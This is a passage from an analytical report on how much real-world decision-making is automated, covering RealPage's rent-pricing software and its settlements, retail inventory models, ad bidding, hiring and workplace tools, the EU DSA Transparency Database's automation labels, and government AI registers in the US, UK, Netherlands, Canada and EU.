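According to the complaint, RealPage trained the product's models on millions of leases and applications, and retrained them three or four times a year. Every night, the software forecast vacancies and applications for each floor plan (a group of similar flats in one building). It compared the forecast with actual lettings and recommended a rent. It also used confidential data from competing landlords, including the rents their tenants paid after discounts.

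In the morning, the property manager could accept the recommended rent, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different one. The software then calculated a price for each flat, allowing for factors such as the view and how long the flat had been empty.

Landlords could also turn on "auto-accept", which approved any rent change within set limits. The default limits were 3% a day and 8% a week, so the software could raise a $2,000 rent to $2,060 overnight, and to $2,160 within a week, without anyone reviewing the change. This setting determined whether the software acted after approval or alone within limits.

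Managers could accept many recommendations at once, but had to reject them one at a time and give a business reason for each. A RealPage adviser reviewed the reasons and could take a dispute to the manager's boss. The extra work of disagreeing made people accept more wrong suggestions in Beck and colleagues' experiment, and it may well have had a similar effect here.

In response to earlier accusations of this kind, RealPage (2024) said that its customers set their own rents, have "100% discretion" to reject its recommendations, and are never punished for doing so.

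### Did the software recommend or decide?

Each side used acceptance rates to support its case. Multifamily Dive, a trade publication, reported the Washington, D.C., figures and RealPage's reply. The last three rows come from the Department of Justice.

| Who gave the figure | What it measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General of Washington, D.C. | How often landlords followed suggested rents | Over 90% |
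| RealPage | Recommendations accepted for new leases | Under 50% |
| Department of Justice | Final rent within 1% of the recommendation | 40–50% |
| Department of Justice | Final rent within 2.5% | Nearly 60% |
| Department of Justice | Final rent within 5% | Over 85% |

RealPage and the Department of Justice roughly agree on the basic rate but disagree about what it means. The Department reasonably argues that a landlord who partly follows a recommendation has still been influenced by it, but the 85% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If yesterday's rent was $2,000 and the software recommends $2,060, a manager who ignores the software and leaves the rent alone is 2.9% below the recommendation, and so still counts as being within 5% of it.

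A rejection doesn't show that the manager set the rent independently either. The $2,000 she kept may be what the software recommended last week. The complaint also alleges that competitors' data affected the prices of individual flats even when a manager overrode the recommendation for the floor plan. Measuring the software's influence requires knowing what rent the manager would have chosen without it. One way to find out is to have managers write down a figure for a sample of flats before they see the recommendation.

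The government's case against RealPage ended in a settlement, which a federal judge had approved by May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Fortune (2025). The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) requires RealPage to stop using other landlords' non-public data when its software generates prices, with a narrow exception for buildings with little history of their own. RealPage may train models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from current leases. It can't impede overrides of its recommended prices or reward landlords for accepting them, and its auto-accept feature may work only within limits that each user sets.

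Renters also sued RealPage and many landlords. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports that 41 landlords and property managers agreed to pay $359.9 million while denying wrongdoing, and that a court gave final approval on 15 October 2026. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) notes that the dismissal covers only the defendants that settled. The renters' claims against RealPage continue, and WSOC-TV reported in May that North Carolina's case was still active.

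So no court has decided whether the software recommended rents or set them. Under the federal settlement, a landlord who sets wide enough limits can still leave pricing almost entirely to the software. The settlement was mainly meant to stop competitors from sharing data and aligning their prices.

A product's market share can also be higher locally than nationally. RealPage said that under 7% of units nationally used its two main products. The Attorney General of Washington, D.C., claimed that 90% of units in the city's larger apartment buildings used RealPage software.

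### Ordering and moving stock

Retailers automated much of their ordering before they used machine learning for it. A simple program orders enough to bring stock, including goods already on the way, up to a target. For a warehouse that sells 40 kettles a day, waits ten days for deliveries and keeps 100 spare, the target is 500. With 180 kettles in stock and 200 on the way, the program orders 120.

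More elaborate methods use more information. *JD.com Improves Fulfillment Efficiency with Data-driven Integrated Assortment Planning and Inventory Allocation* (2025) describes how JD.com, a large Chinese retailer, previously distributed products among its warehouses. One of its methods solved an optimisation problem for each product, based on demand forecasts, minimum safety stocks and other business requirements. People set such limits in advance, and the program calculates the quantities.

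*DeepStock* (2026) reports a much larger handover to a learned model. By October 2025, Alibaba was using the model for every combination of product and warehouse it managed, over a million in all. The model was trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its choices. After the main rollout, Alibaba kept monitoring how quickly stock sold and when the model needed retraining. With so many combinations, staff could hardly have reviewed each order.

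The researchers measured the effect on international products by calculating what the previous algorithm would have done in April 2025. The new policy sold through stock one day faster, with no distinguishable difference in how often products ran out. Alibaba estimated that it could hold 350 million yuan less stock, or 7% of an assumed 5 billion, and save about 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs. That is less than $2 million a year for a system covering a million combinations, so counting decisions would greatly overstate how much money depended on the switch.

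The learned policy also replaced another algorithm, so people may not have given up any control.

JD.com has tested a learned ordering model on a smaller scale. *ORPR* (2025) reports that after a 30-day experiment, the model was managing stock for 331 products, with lower costs. The results exclude sales lost when products ran out, because the researchers couldn't measure them. The language model in *Rethinking Supply Chain Planning* (2025) had only an advisory role, helping human planners prepare and correct their plans. The time planners spent processing and analysing data each week fell by about 40%.

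There is less evidence that AI agents run supply chains. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to score how independently such agents work and tests it in a simulation of the "beer game", a teaching exercise in which companies pass orders along a supply chain. In the simulation, more autonomy helped companies further from the customer and harmed those closer. This result helps evaluate the scoring method but doesn't show how many companies use agents.

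Trumpler and colleagues also mention Pactum, a vendor whose agents negotiate with some of Walmart's many smaller suppliers. The Walmart example doesn't show how many contracts the agents agreed to without a human buyer's approval.

### Buying advertisements

Online advertising leaves no time for a person to approve each bid, because the auction for each advertising space takes place while the page loads. Google's Smart Bidding is a well-documented example. The advertiser writes the advertisements, sets a budget and chooses a goal, such as paying an average of £50 per sale. For each auction, Google's models use information such as the viewer's device and location and the time of day to estimate how likely a click is to lead to a sale.

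In simplified form, the bid is the target cost per sale multiplied by the probability of a sale. With a £50 target, the software bids £1 for a click with a 2% chance of a sale and £2.50 for one with a 5% chance. The advertiser sees reports afterwards and can change the goal or stop the campaign. Google may spend up to twice the average daily budget on a busy day, but for most campaigns it limits the monthly total to 30.4 times the daily figure. An advertiser with a £100 daily budget could therefore spend £200 in one day but no more than £3,040 in a month.

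A budget limits how much the advertiser can lose, but doesn't show whether the bids were worthwhile. Google estimates the value of each click, sets the bid, runs the auction and collects the money. It also usually supplies the report on how well the advertisements worked. An advertiser can check that report by switching off its advertisements in some regions and comparing sales there with sales elsewhere, though a small business may have too few sales for a clear result.

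In October 2025, Meta told investors that advertisers were spending at a rate of over $60 billion a year through tools it described as completely "end-to-end" AI-powered. This is the vendor's own description, and advertisers still set budgets and goals. The share of advertising that is "programmatic" is a more common statistic, but it is less useful because it also includes deals that people negotiated and software only carried out.

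Platforms also decide who sees an advertisement. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues ran job advertisements on Facebook with identical targeting settings. The advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience 90% male, while those for supermarket cashiers reached one 85% female. Even if an employer reviews every application by hand, software may therefore have influenced who applied.

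### Screening job applicants

*Recruitment rewired* (2026), from the UK regulator, the ICO, also shows how employers come to make solely automated hiring decisions without realising it. It draws on over 30 employers that took part voluntarily, rather than on an audit. These employers may well be more careful than others, in which case the problem is worse elsewhere.

The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. Employers often start with yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK. The ICO treats these as fixed rules, not automated decisions.

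A tool then scores the remaining applicants on evidence such as written answers, psychometric tests, games or interview transcripts. The recruiter sets weights for qualities like adaptability. In a case study from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager sees each applicant's answers along with a red, amber or green score. She is trained to review all the scores, but in practice she concentrates on the green applicants, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red rejections solely automated, even though she clicks the button to reject each applicant.

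Suppose the tool marks 1,600 applicants green, 2,400 amber and 4,000 red. The employer could truthfully say that a person carefully assessed everyone it hired, but the tool alone rejected 4,000 people. The manager may catch many of the weak applicants wrongly marked green but almost none of the strong ones wrongly marked red. She is also unlikely to find out about the mistaken rejections later, because she never sees those people work.

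The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. That figure may include rejections made by fixed rules rather than AI.

### Managing workers

The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) is the broadest survey of software that fully or partly automates managers' tasks after workers are hired. It asked over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 kinds of tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. The table shows the share of managers whose firms had at least one tool of each type.

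| Country | Any tool | Instruct | Monitor | Evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | About 90% | About 90% | About 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

American firms also used more tools. The OECD reports that 76% of US managers said their firms had at least ten of the 15, while European firms most often had three to five.

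These figures don't measure AI control. The definition includes software that only collects data about workers, so an electronic time clock could count, and monitoring tools don't make decisions by themselves. Tools for instructing workers come closer to control because they allocate shifts, tasks and clients, but the survey doesn't show how often managers change those allocations. Across all six countries, 14% of firms had tools for sanctioning poor performance, compared with 23% for rewarding good performance.

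Among managers who used the tools, 60% thought their own decisions had improved. The most common concern, which 28% reported, was that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision.

Shift-planning software typically forecasts how busy a shop will be each hour, works out how many staff it needs and assigns people within limits such as their contracted hours. A manager who swaps two people's shifts doesn't change the total amount of work available. In a warehouse, software may tell workers which item to fetch next. Someone who picks 100 items an hour gets an instruction every 36 seconds on average, so a supervisor can't realistically approve each one.

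Disciplinary decisions are less frequent, which leaves more time to review them. In documents The Verge published in 2019, a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system tracked warehouse workers' productivity and generated warnings or terminations without input from supervisors. Amazon said supervisors could override the process, which gave them formal authority but doesn't show whether they or the system made the decisions in practice.

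The EU's Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or terminate the account of someone who works through a digital platform. The rule doesn't cover ordinary warehouse employees. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

### Why companies' use of AI is poorly documented

Most companies have no general duty to report which decisions they automate. California requires driverless taxi companies to report how many rides they provide, but a retailer can automate a million inventory decisions without reporting them.

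Employers may have a lot of leeway in deciding whether a disclosure law applies to them. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an audit for bias. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. The researchers therefore couldn't tell whether the other 373 were breaking the law, had no such tools, or had decided that the law didn't cover the tools they used.

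Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. RealPage's default limits became widely known through the government's lawsuit. Companies that publish research voluntarily are more likely to describe successful systems than failed ones. The ICO's report doesn't name the employers or their tools. Assad and colleagues, economists who studied pricing software at German petrol stations, didn't know which stations had adopted it and had to infer this from sudden changes in how the stations set prices.

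Other companies may not know that they use AI. After a business buys an ordinary payroll or recruitment package, the supplier can add a machine-learning model in an update. The business may then sincerely answer no when a survey asks whether it uses AI to make decisions. The ICO found that some employers gave applicants only general information about their hiring tools or referred them to a supplier's privacy policy.

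Software suppliers may be able to answer this question better than their customers can. RealPage could measure how often landlords across the country accepted its rent recommendations and how far their final rents differed from the recommended ones, while each landlord could see only its own buildings. Surveys that ask only the companies using such software will miss this information.

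## How much content moderation is automated, and can the public record be trusted?

Unlike most companies, online platforms in the EU have to report which of their decisions they automate. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that removes a post, hides a product listing or suspends an account must send the user a "statement of reasons". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the platform must also file a copy, without personal data, in the DSA Transparency Database, which anyone can search.

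The database opened in September 2023. It lists individual decisions, whereas most registers list AI systems. A system that removes ten million posts should therefore appear in ten million entries.

### What one entry contains

The European Commission's *API and Schema* sets out the fields and the values that platforms may enter. Here is part of an invented entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Restriction | Removal of content |
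| Ground | Incompatible with terms and conditions |
| Category | Scams and/or fraud |
| Information source | Own voluntary initiative |
| Content date | 2026-09-01 |
| Date the restriction started | 2026-09-03 |
| Facts relied on | "Video promotes a fake investment scheme" |
| Automated detection | Yes |
| Automated decision | Not automated |

Detection and decision have separate fields because finding a post and deciding what to do about it are different jobs. In this entry, a model flagged the video and a moderator decided to remove it. If a user had reported the video and a model had removed it, the last two answers would be "No" and "Fully automated".

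A platform must report whether detection was automated (yes or no) and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. The schema does not define these options. Suppose a moderator decides that an image breaks the rules, and software then removes 10,000 copies of it. The platform could call those removals "not automated" because a person judged the image, "fully automated" because nobody looked at the copies, or "partially automated" because both are true.

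"Automated" doesn't necessarily mean AI either. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) notes that platforms identify terrorist and copyrighted material mostly by hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. Hash-matching is closer to rule-based automation than to a model that judges whether an unfamiliar post is hateful, but the database doesn't distinguish between the two.

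The database also has no entries for posts that platforms leave up, so, like a count of blocked payments, it covers only some of the decisions that software makes.

### What the 43% measures

In September 2026, the European Commission's home page for the database showed 3,804,771,378 entries over 180 days, or about 21 million a day, and 367 active platforms. Platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

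Much of the database is about shopping, so this figure is not the share of social media moderation that machines do alone. Maynard found in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* that Google Shopping accounts for the large majority of entries since 2023, almost all of them for product listings. On Maynard's data page, the 60 largest filers account for about 99.97% of entries. Two of the three most common violations listed on the Commission's home page concern unsafe or prohibited products and consumer information.

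One company's choice of label can therefore change the overall share of entries marked "fully automated". Suppose a shopping site files 1.5 billion of the 3.8 billion entries and marks them all "partially automated". If it switched to "fully automated", the overall share would rise from 43% to about 82% without any change in how the site moderates.

The volume of entries also varies a lot. The European Commission's search page listed 3.05 billion in mid-July 2026, and the Commission listed 3.65 billion four weeks later. InfoCom's *Δύο χρόνια Πράξη για τις Ψηφιακές Υπηρεσίες* (2026) reports over nine billion decisions in the first half of 2025. The automated share may change from one year to the next simply because a large marketplace filed more or fewer entries.

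### Automation and speed

Studies of social media usually exclude marketplaces. Papaevangelou and Votta analysed 439 million entries that eight large platforms filed between September 2023 and January 2024. They found that the platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically and applied 99% of them uniformly across the EU or the slightly larger European Economic Area.

TikTok filed 54% of these entries, so the result largely describes TikTok. The result probably also counts partially automated decisions. Facebook and Instagram filed another 24%, and *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither platform marked any decision as fully automated in the database's early data.

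Papaevangelou and Votta also found that automation was associated with faster decisions. TikTok more often relied on manual detection and decisions for content it restricted only in France, and the median delay after posting for that content was over 30 days. YouTube's median delay sometimes exceeded 100 days, and was longer when people reviewed the content. Automation may not have caused all of the difference, because platforms probably leave harder cases to people, and users may not report a post until weeks after it appears.

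Researchers can check the moderation entries by looking at how long decisions took, since people who review posts by hand should usually take some time. X reported that it moderated everything by hand and on the same day. Papaevangelou and Votta judged its data unreliable, partly because X's transparency reports mentioned automated tools.

*When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.58 billion entries from the same eight platforms around the 2024 European elections. X's entries were no more plausible than before, as its delay was still exactly zero. The paper found no meaningful change in moderation around the elections, but could not determine whether the platforms had changed little or their changes were not visible in the database.

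### Two accounts of the same six months

Platforms must also publish transparency reports, which give totals instead of individual decisions. These used to come in different formats, but a common template now applies to data from July 2025 onwards, and its categories match the database's. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says this makes it possible to check the reports against the database at scale.

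*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares all 630 million entries from the eight platforms for the second half of 2025 with the platforms' first reports in the new format.

TikTok marked 91% of its database entries as fully automated, and its report gave a fairly similar share. Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, still marked none as fully automated, although their reports describe extensive automated moderation. Facebook's database and report figures nearly matched once the researchers counted partially automated decisions as automated. Meta may therefore label decisions "partially automated" in the database but count them as automated in its reports.

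Pinterest's two descriptions of its moderation are harder to reconcile. In the database, it marked 99% of its entries as detected without automation and decided with partial automation, but in its report it described very high levels of fully automated moderation. Possibly, a person finds and judges one image and software then removes the copies. This would also fit Pinterest's median delay of 372 days after posting, since the software could be finding copies that users saved long before. Trujillo and colleagues don't establish the cause.

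These labeling choices greatly affect the share of decisions recorded as fully automated. TikTok's fully automated entries alone make up about 24% of the 630 million. If Meta had marked all its entries as fully automated, the share would have been at least 62%, and if Pinterest had done so too, at least 89%. Some of those decisions surely involved people, so 89% is not an estimate of the true share. The database can't show where the true share lies between 24% and 89%.

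The platforms' accounts also disagree about how many decisions they made. The table compares actions that platforms took on their own initiative for violations of their terms:

| Platform | Actions in the database (millions) | Actions in its own report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
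| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| X | None | 20.87 |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 | 48.25 |

Altogether, the reports contain about 794 million actions and the database about 625 million. Some of the gap may come from different ways of counting. If a platform suspends an account with 500 posts, it could reasonably count one action or 501. But YouTube reported about 176 times as many actions on user content as it filed in the database, and X filed none of the 20.87 million it reported.

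A platform's report and its entries can also differ on the share of decisions that were automated, even when their totals match. YouTube's report and entries give nearly identical counts for advertisements, but the report shows a much higher share of automated decisions.

The reports also include platforms' own estimates of how well their automated systems work, which the database omits. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% but a recall of only 52%, where recall is the share of violating content that a system catches. Both figures can be right. Suppose 100 posts in a million break the rules, and a system catches 52 of them and wrongly flags two others. It classifies 99.995% of all posts correctly but misses nearly half of those that break the rules. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for user content and 99.96% for advertisements. The gap is so wide that YouTube probably calculated the two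 figures differently.

### Why a mandatory field still failed

The database checks the format of each entry but not its accuracy. The software rejects "maybe" in the automated decision field, but it accepts "Not automated" even if a model removed the post.

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) examined 25 real entries, one from each of 25 platforms, and found similar problems in other fields. One entry had "VIDE", the French word for "empty", in the mandatory field for the facts behind the decision. According to another, the staff who made the decision didn't know the date of the content and entered the date of the decision instead so that they could upload the entry. In 18 of the 25, the free text did not explain why the content broke the rule. That figure is rough, because the sample is small and a language model did the coding, which Brandes then checked. But the "VIDE" and date entries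 are clear examples of empty or false information that passes a format check.

The copied date also matters for the case against X, because a delay of zero could mean either that software made the decisions or that X entered the wrong content dates. The speed check shows that something is probably wrong with X's entries, but not which field is wrong.

Comparing the entries with X's report doesn't settle this either, because X files entries only for illegal content that somebody has notified it about, while its report also covers the 20.87 million actions it took on its own initiative. Even if X used automation only for those actions, it would still have to explain how people reported and reviewed practically every illegal post on the day it appeared, including posts made just before midnight. Almost all of X's entries also list the content as synthetic media, a category TikTok never used.

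Trujillo and colleagues gave X's database entries 1 out of 5, the lowest possible score, but gave its transparency report 4.67, the same score as Facebook and Instagram. They suspect that independent teams prepare the entries and the report. If so, comparing the two is more informative, because one team's mistake won't automatically appear in both. But X controls both, so even perfect agreement would not prove that either is true.

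The Commission says it constantly monitors data quality and runs consistency checks, but these evidently haven't resolved the main contradictions. In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) audited the first 100 days of entries and, according to Papaevangelou and Votta, found that X had filed about 466,000 entries while reporting over 2 million actions for the same period. Two years later, X's two accounts of its moderation still didn't match, and Facebook and Instagram still marked nothing as fully automated. A mandatory field with a fixed set of answers is of limited use if companies interpret the answers differently and nobody makes them correct the differences.

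### Fixing the record, and what it is already good for

Trujillo and colleagues want the Commission to define "fully automated", "partially automated" and "not automated" more precisely, and to make more of the database's fields mandatory. They also propose that software check every transparency report against the official template before publication. This would have caught TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube giving accuracy figures by country when the template required them by language. Facebook and Instagram's choice of "partially automated" would still have passed, because it is a valid answer.

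Catching a wrong label requires evidence from inside the company. Tessa, Amram and colleagues proposed comparing the database and the reports with each other and with platforms' internal data. An auditor could take a random sample of 1,000 entries marked "Not automated" and ask the company for the log showing which moderator opened each post and when.

Another proposal is to register each report's file with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Reports can change after publication. Snap, which owns Snapchat, published its report for late 2025 on 27 February 2026 and replaced it on 1 April with *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026). Researchers who compare a report with the database therefore need to record which version they used.

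On 2 December 2026 the European Commission met the largest platforms and national regulators to discuss data quality and inconsistencies between the two records. Its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* says participants committed to cooperate on publishing the most accurate data possible, but announces no new definitions, audits or deadlines.

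*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) raised the possibility that platforms would use the database mainly to show compliance. The database has still let outsiders catch errors. Researchers found X's implausible entries without a lawsuit or a leak, because X had to file dates alongside its answers about automation. No comparable public record exists for loan refusals or rejected job applications. The database is also reasonable evidence about an individual platform when that platform's different accounts agree, as TikTok's roughly do on automation, though not on the number of actions.

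The database would also be more useful if it recorded whether users appealed each decision and whether the platform reversed it. It has no field for either, so researchers can't use it to compare reversals of automated decisions with reversals of human ones. InfoCom reports that users have challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems since the DSA took effect, and that platforms reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million. The 30% figure isn't an error rate for moderation as a whole, because people are more likely to appeal when they think the platform was wrong.

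## Which government decisions use AI, and what do official registers leave out?

Unlike the DSA database, governments' lists of their own AI mostly cover systems or use cases, so a reader may learn that a benefits agency has a fraud model but not how many people the model has affected.

The United States has one of the largest of these lists. Federal agencies report their AI use cases every year to the White House Office of Management and Budget. The 2025 inventory came out in April 2026 and contains 3,611 use cases, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Agencies labelled 445 of them "high-impact", including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) lists 1,818, or about half, as deployed or piloted. Most of the others are still in development, and agencies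 have retired some.

### Did federal use of AI double?

Government Executive reports 105% growth since 2024, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports nearly 70%. Both figures are correct but use different baselines.

The 105% increase is calculated from the 1,757 use cases listed in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) on 17 December 2024, one day after the deadline. That version had no entries from the Departments of Justice, Transportation or Education. Late filings brought the 2024 total to 2,133, and the increase from that total to 3,611 is 69%. The 69% figure is better because the 105% figure is partly a result of agencies filing late.

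Even 69% overstates the growth in use. NASA's reported use cases rose from 18 to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop there had been no major change in the agency's strategy or actual use. NASA had started to include research projects it previously left out. Without NASA in either year, the total rises by about 51%.

NASA's earlier figure was low for a similar reason. It had one of the two highest counts of AI use cases in fiscal year 2022, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that officials from NASA and the Department of Energy attributed the drop in their 2024 totals to a clarified definition of research. NASA's count therefore fell and rose again largely because of changes in what it had to list.

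Agencies can also take years to list a system. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 43 use cases at the tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), that began before August 2022 but entered the agency's internal inventory only in 2023 or later. A system that looks for insider threats among users of IRS computers began in November 2022 but wasn't listed until June 2025. Using the listing date as the start date would therefore put its adoption about two and a half years late.

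### What the US inventory leaves out

The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies don't have to file. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also exempts national security systems and most basic and applied research. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) adds that the inventory doesn't cover AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting effort that President Trump launched in 2025.

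Agencies can report 20 common uses of commercial AI collectively, unless a use is high-impact. Most of these are office tasks such as summarising reports, but one is "managing or implementing security controls". An agency could therefore use a single line to cover software that locks suspected intruders out of its network, and readers would not learn whether a person approves each lockout.

Agencies may withhold use cases from the public version of their AI inventories for legal reasons, but not to avoid embarrassment. At the IRS, 65 of the 126 active use cases in June 2025 were too sensitive to publish or were exempt research. GAO also found AI tools for building criminal cases that were missing even from the internal list. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 through 2024.

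The published entries also contain gaps and errors. In its 2023 review, GAO found that only five of 20 agencies gave comprehensive information about every use case, and that two had listed uses they later decided weren't AI. In 2025 it still found duplicate entries and empty fields, and nine agencies had not fully carried out its recommendation to fix their inventories. But GAO considered the data good enough for a general overview of totals.

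Tracking one system over time is harder than counting all the systems. OMB requires an ID for each use case but lets agencies delete the ID column before publishing. If an agency renames its "claims fraud detector" to "payment integrity model", an outsider may count one retirement and one new system. Brookings had to match entries by agency and name, and could match only a little over 1,000 use cases across the 2024 and 2025 inventories.

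No field records whether a person makes the decision, which is the most important omission. Agencies describe each system's outputs, and for deployed high-impact uses they must also report on testing, monitoring, staff training, fail-safes and appeals. Brookings found that more than 85% of those high-impact entries lacked some of the required information. Even complete entries wouldn't show whether a model advises a caseworker or stops a payment by itself, because either could have trained operators and an appeals process.

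### When is AI "a principal basis" for a decision?

An agency must test an AI system labeled high-impact before deploying it, assess its effects, and monitor it. If the system doesn't meet these requirements and has no waiver, the agency must stop using it.

In April 2025, OMB's director set the current test for high-impact AI in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). Under this test, AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to government services. The Biden administration's test also covered systems that "significantly influence" such outcomes.

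Some uses are presumed to be high-impact, including deciding who gets benefits, diagnosing patients and assessing the risk posed by visa applicants. An agency can decide otherwise if an official explains in writing why the use doesn't meet the definition of high-impact. FedScoop counts 110 entries in the 2025 inventory that agencies presumed to be high-impact but decided were not.

Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that many agencies had justified these decisions by denying that the AI was a principal basis, a definition she considers "extremely narrow". Of the uses that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024 and Brookings could match, 175 kept an equivalent label in 2025 and 32 lost it. More than half of those 32 lost it on the grounds that the AI wasn't "the principal basis" for a decision. OMB's memo instead says "a principal basis", which allows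 a decision to have several.

Some of the downgraded systems help FBI field offices triage threats. Suppose such a system ranks 500 tips and agents have time to read only 100. The ranking then determines which 400 tips nobody reads that day. The FBI could still argue that AI isn't the principal basis for any investigation, because agents decide what to do about each tip they read.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, objects that it "can be really hard to tell" whether AI is a principal basis for a decision. She thinks it would be much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process.

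An easier test would cover far more systems, though. If a caseworker has AI summarise a 60-page file and then reads the whole file, the AI is part of the process but hardly needs the same precautions as a model that scores claimants for fraud. Agencies already leave gaps in the paperwork for most of their deployed high-impact systems, and they might fill it in even less carefully if it were required for several times as many.

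The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, has tried to make the narrow test workable. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, calls the test "functional, not formal", meaning that it depends on where the justification for a decision comes from. An AI summary generally isn't a principal basis for a decision if an official reads the applicant's documents and bases the decision on them. The AI's output is a principal basis if officials ratify it without independently reviewing the documents, even though a person signs the decision. This is close to the distinction between formal and real authority.

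It is hard to prove which of these happened, because an official who has already seen the AI's conclusion can easily write a justification that cites the right documents. OPM even considers AI that scores and ranks job candidates to be typically not high-impact, provided an official can trace each score to the adopted criteria, reviews it and certifies the result. But it tells agencies to check the accuracy of document screening by sampling, especially where a decision would remove an applicant. If agencies do these checks and record what the reviewers missed, they will have something close to an error-catch rate. Without the checks, the narrow test relies on each agency's description of its own reviewers.

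### Registers in other countries

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form on which public bodies describe their algorithmic tools. Since 2024, government policy, though not statute, has required central departments and many of their agencies to publish a record of any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. Unlike the US inventory, the form has sections on how often staff use the tool and what people decide or review. But departments were slow to fill it in. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the government's website for these records had only 33 that January. More have appeared since, but when a department has no records there, readers still can't tell whether it has no such tools or hasn't reported them.

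The Dutch government opened its algorithm register in December 2022. Public bodies mostly file voluntarily, and their entries describe any human intervention. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit identified 433 AI systems across 70 central government organisations, some of them still experiments, and found only 5% of the systems in the register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half. The register passed 1,000 entries in 2025, but a register that long can still omit most of a government's AI when many entries come from municipalities or describe algorithms that don't learn.

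In Canada, a federal department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it automates all or part of an administrative decision. The assessment is a questionnaire that scores the system from level I to level IV. Systems at levels I and II may decide alone, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. In 2024, when the government had published only 18 assessments, a team led by Joanna Redden of Western University listed 303 automated tools in the federal government. Many of these may not have needed an assessment, because the list included research projects and internal tools. In late 2025 the government published a separate register of more than 400 AI systems.

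The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, including those that help decide who gets public benefits. Suppliers must register these systems, and public authorities must register their use of them. Entries on policing, migration and border control will go in a section closed to the public. The database has no separate field for who decides, but suppliers of most other systems must attach instructions that cover human oversight. As passed in 2024, the Act also requires suppliers to register systems that fall in a high-risk area but that they consider exempt. This would make decisions like the 110 American ones easier to check.

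The EU database can't yet provide any information about use. Legislators postponed the rules for these high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duty to register has little effect until then.

| Register | Who files | Programs with fixed rules | Human involvement | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US inventory | Most federal agencies | Excluded | No field | 3,611 (2025) |
| UK recording standard | Central departments and many agencies, under policy | Complex ones included | Free text on human decisions and review | 33 (January 2025) |
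| Dutch register | Public bodies, mostly voluntarily | Included | Description of human intervention | Over 1,000 (2025) |
| Canadian impact assessments | Federal departments | Included | Score determines whether a person must decide | 18 (2024) |
| EU database | Suppliers and public authorities | Excluded | In suppliers' instructions | Not yet in effect |

### Visas, health cover and childcare benefits

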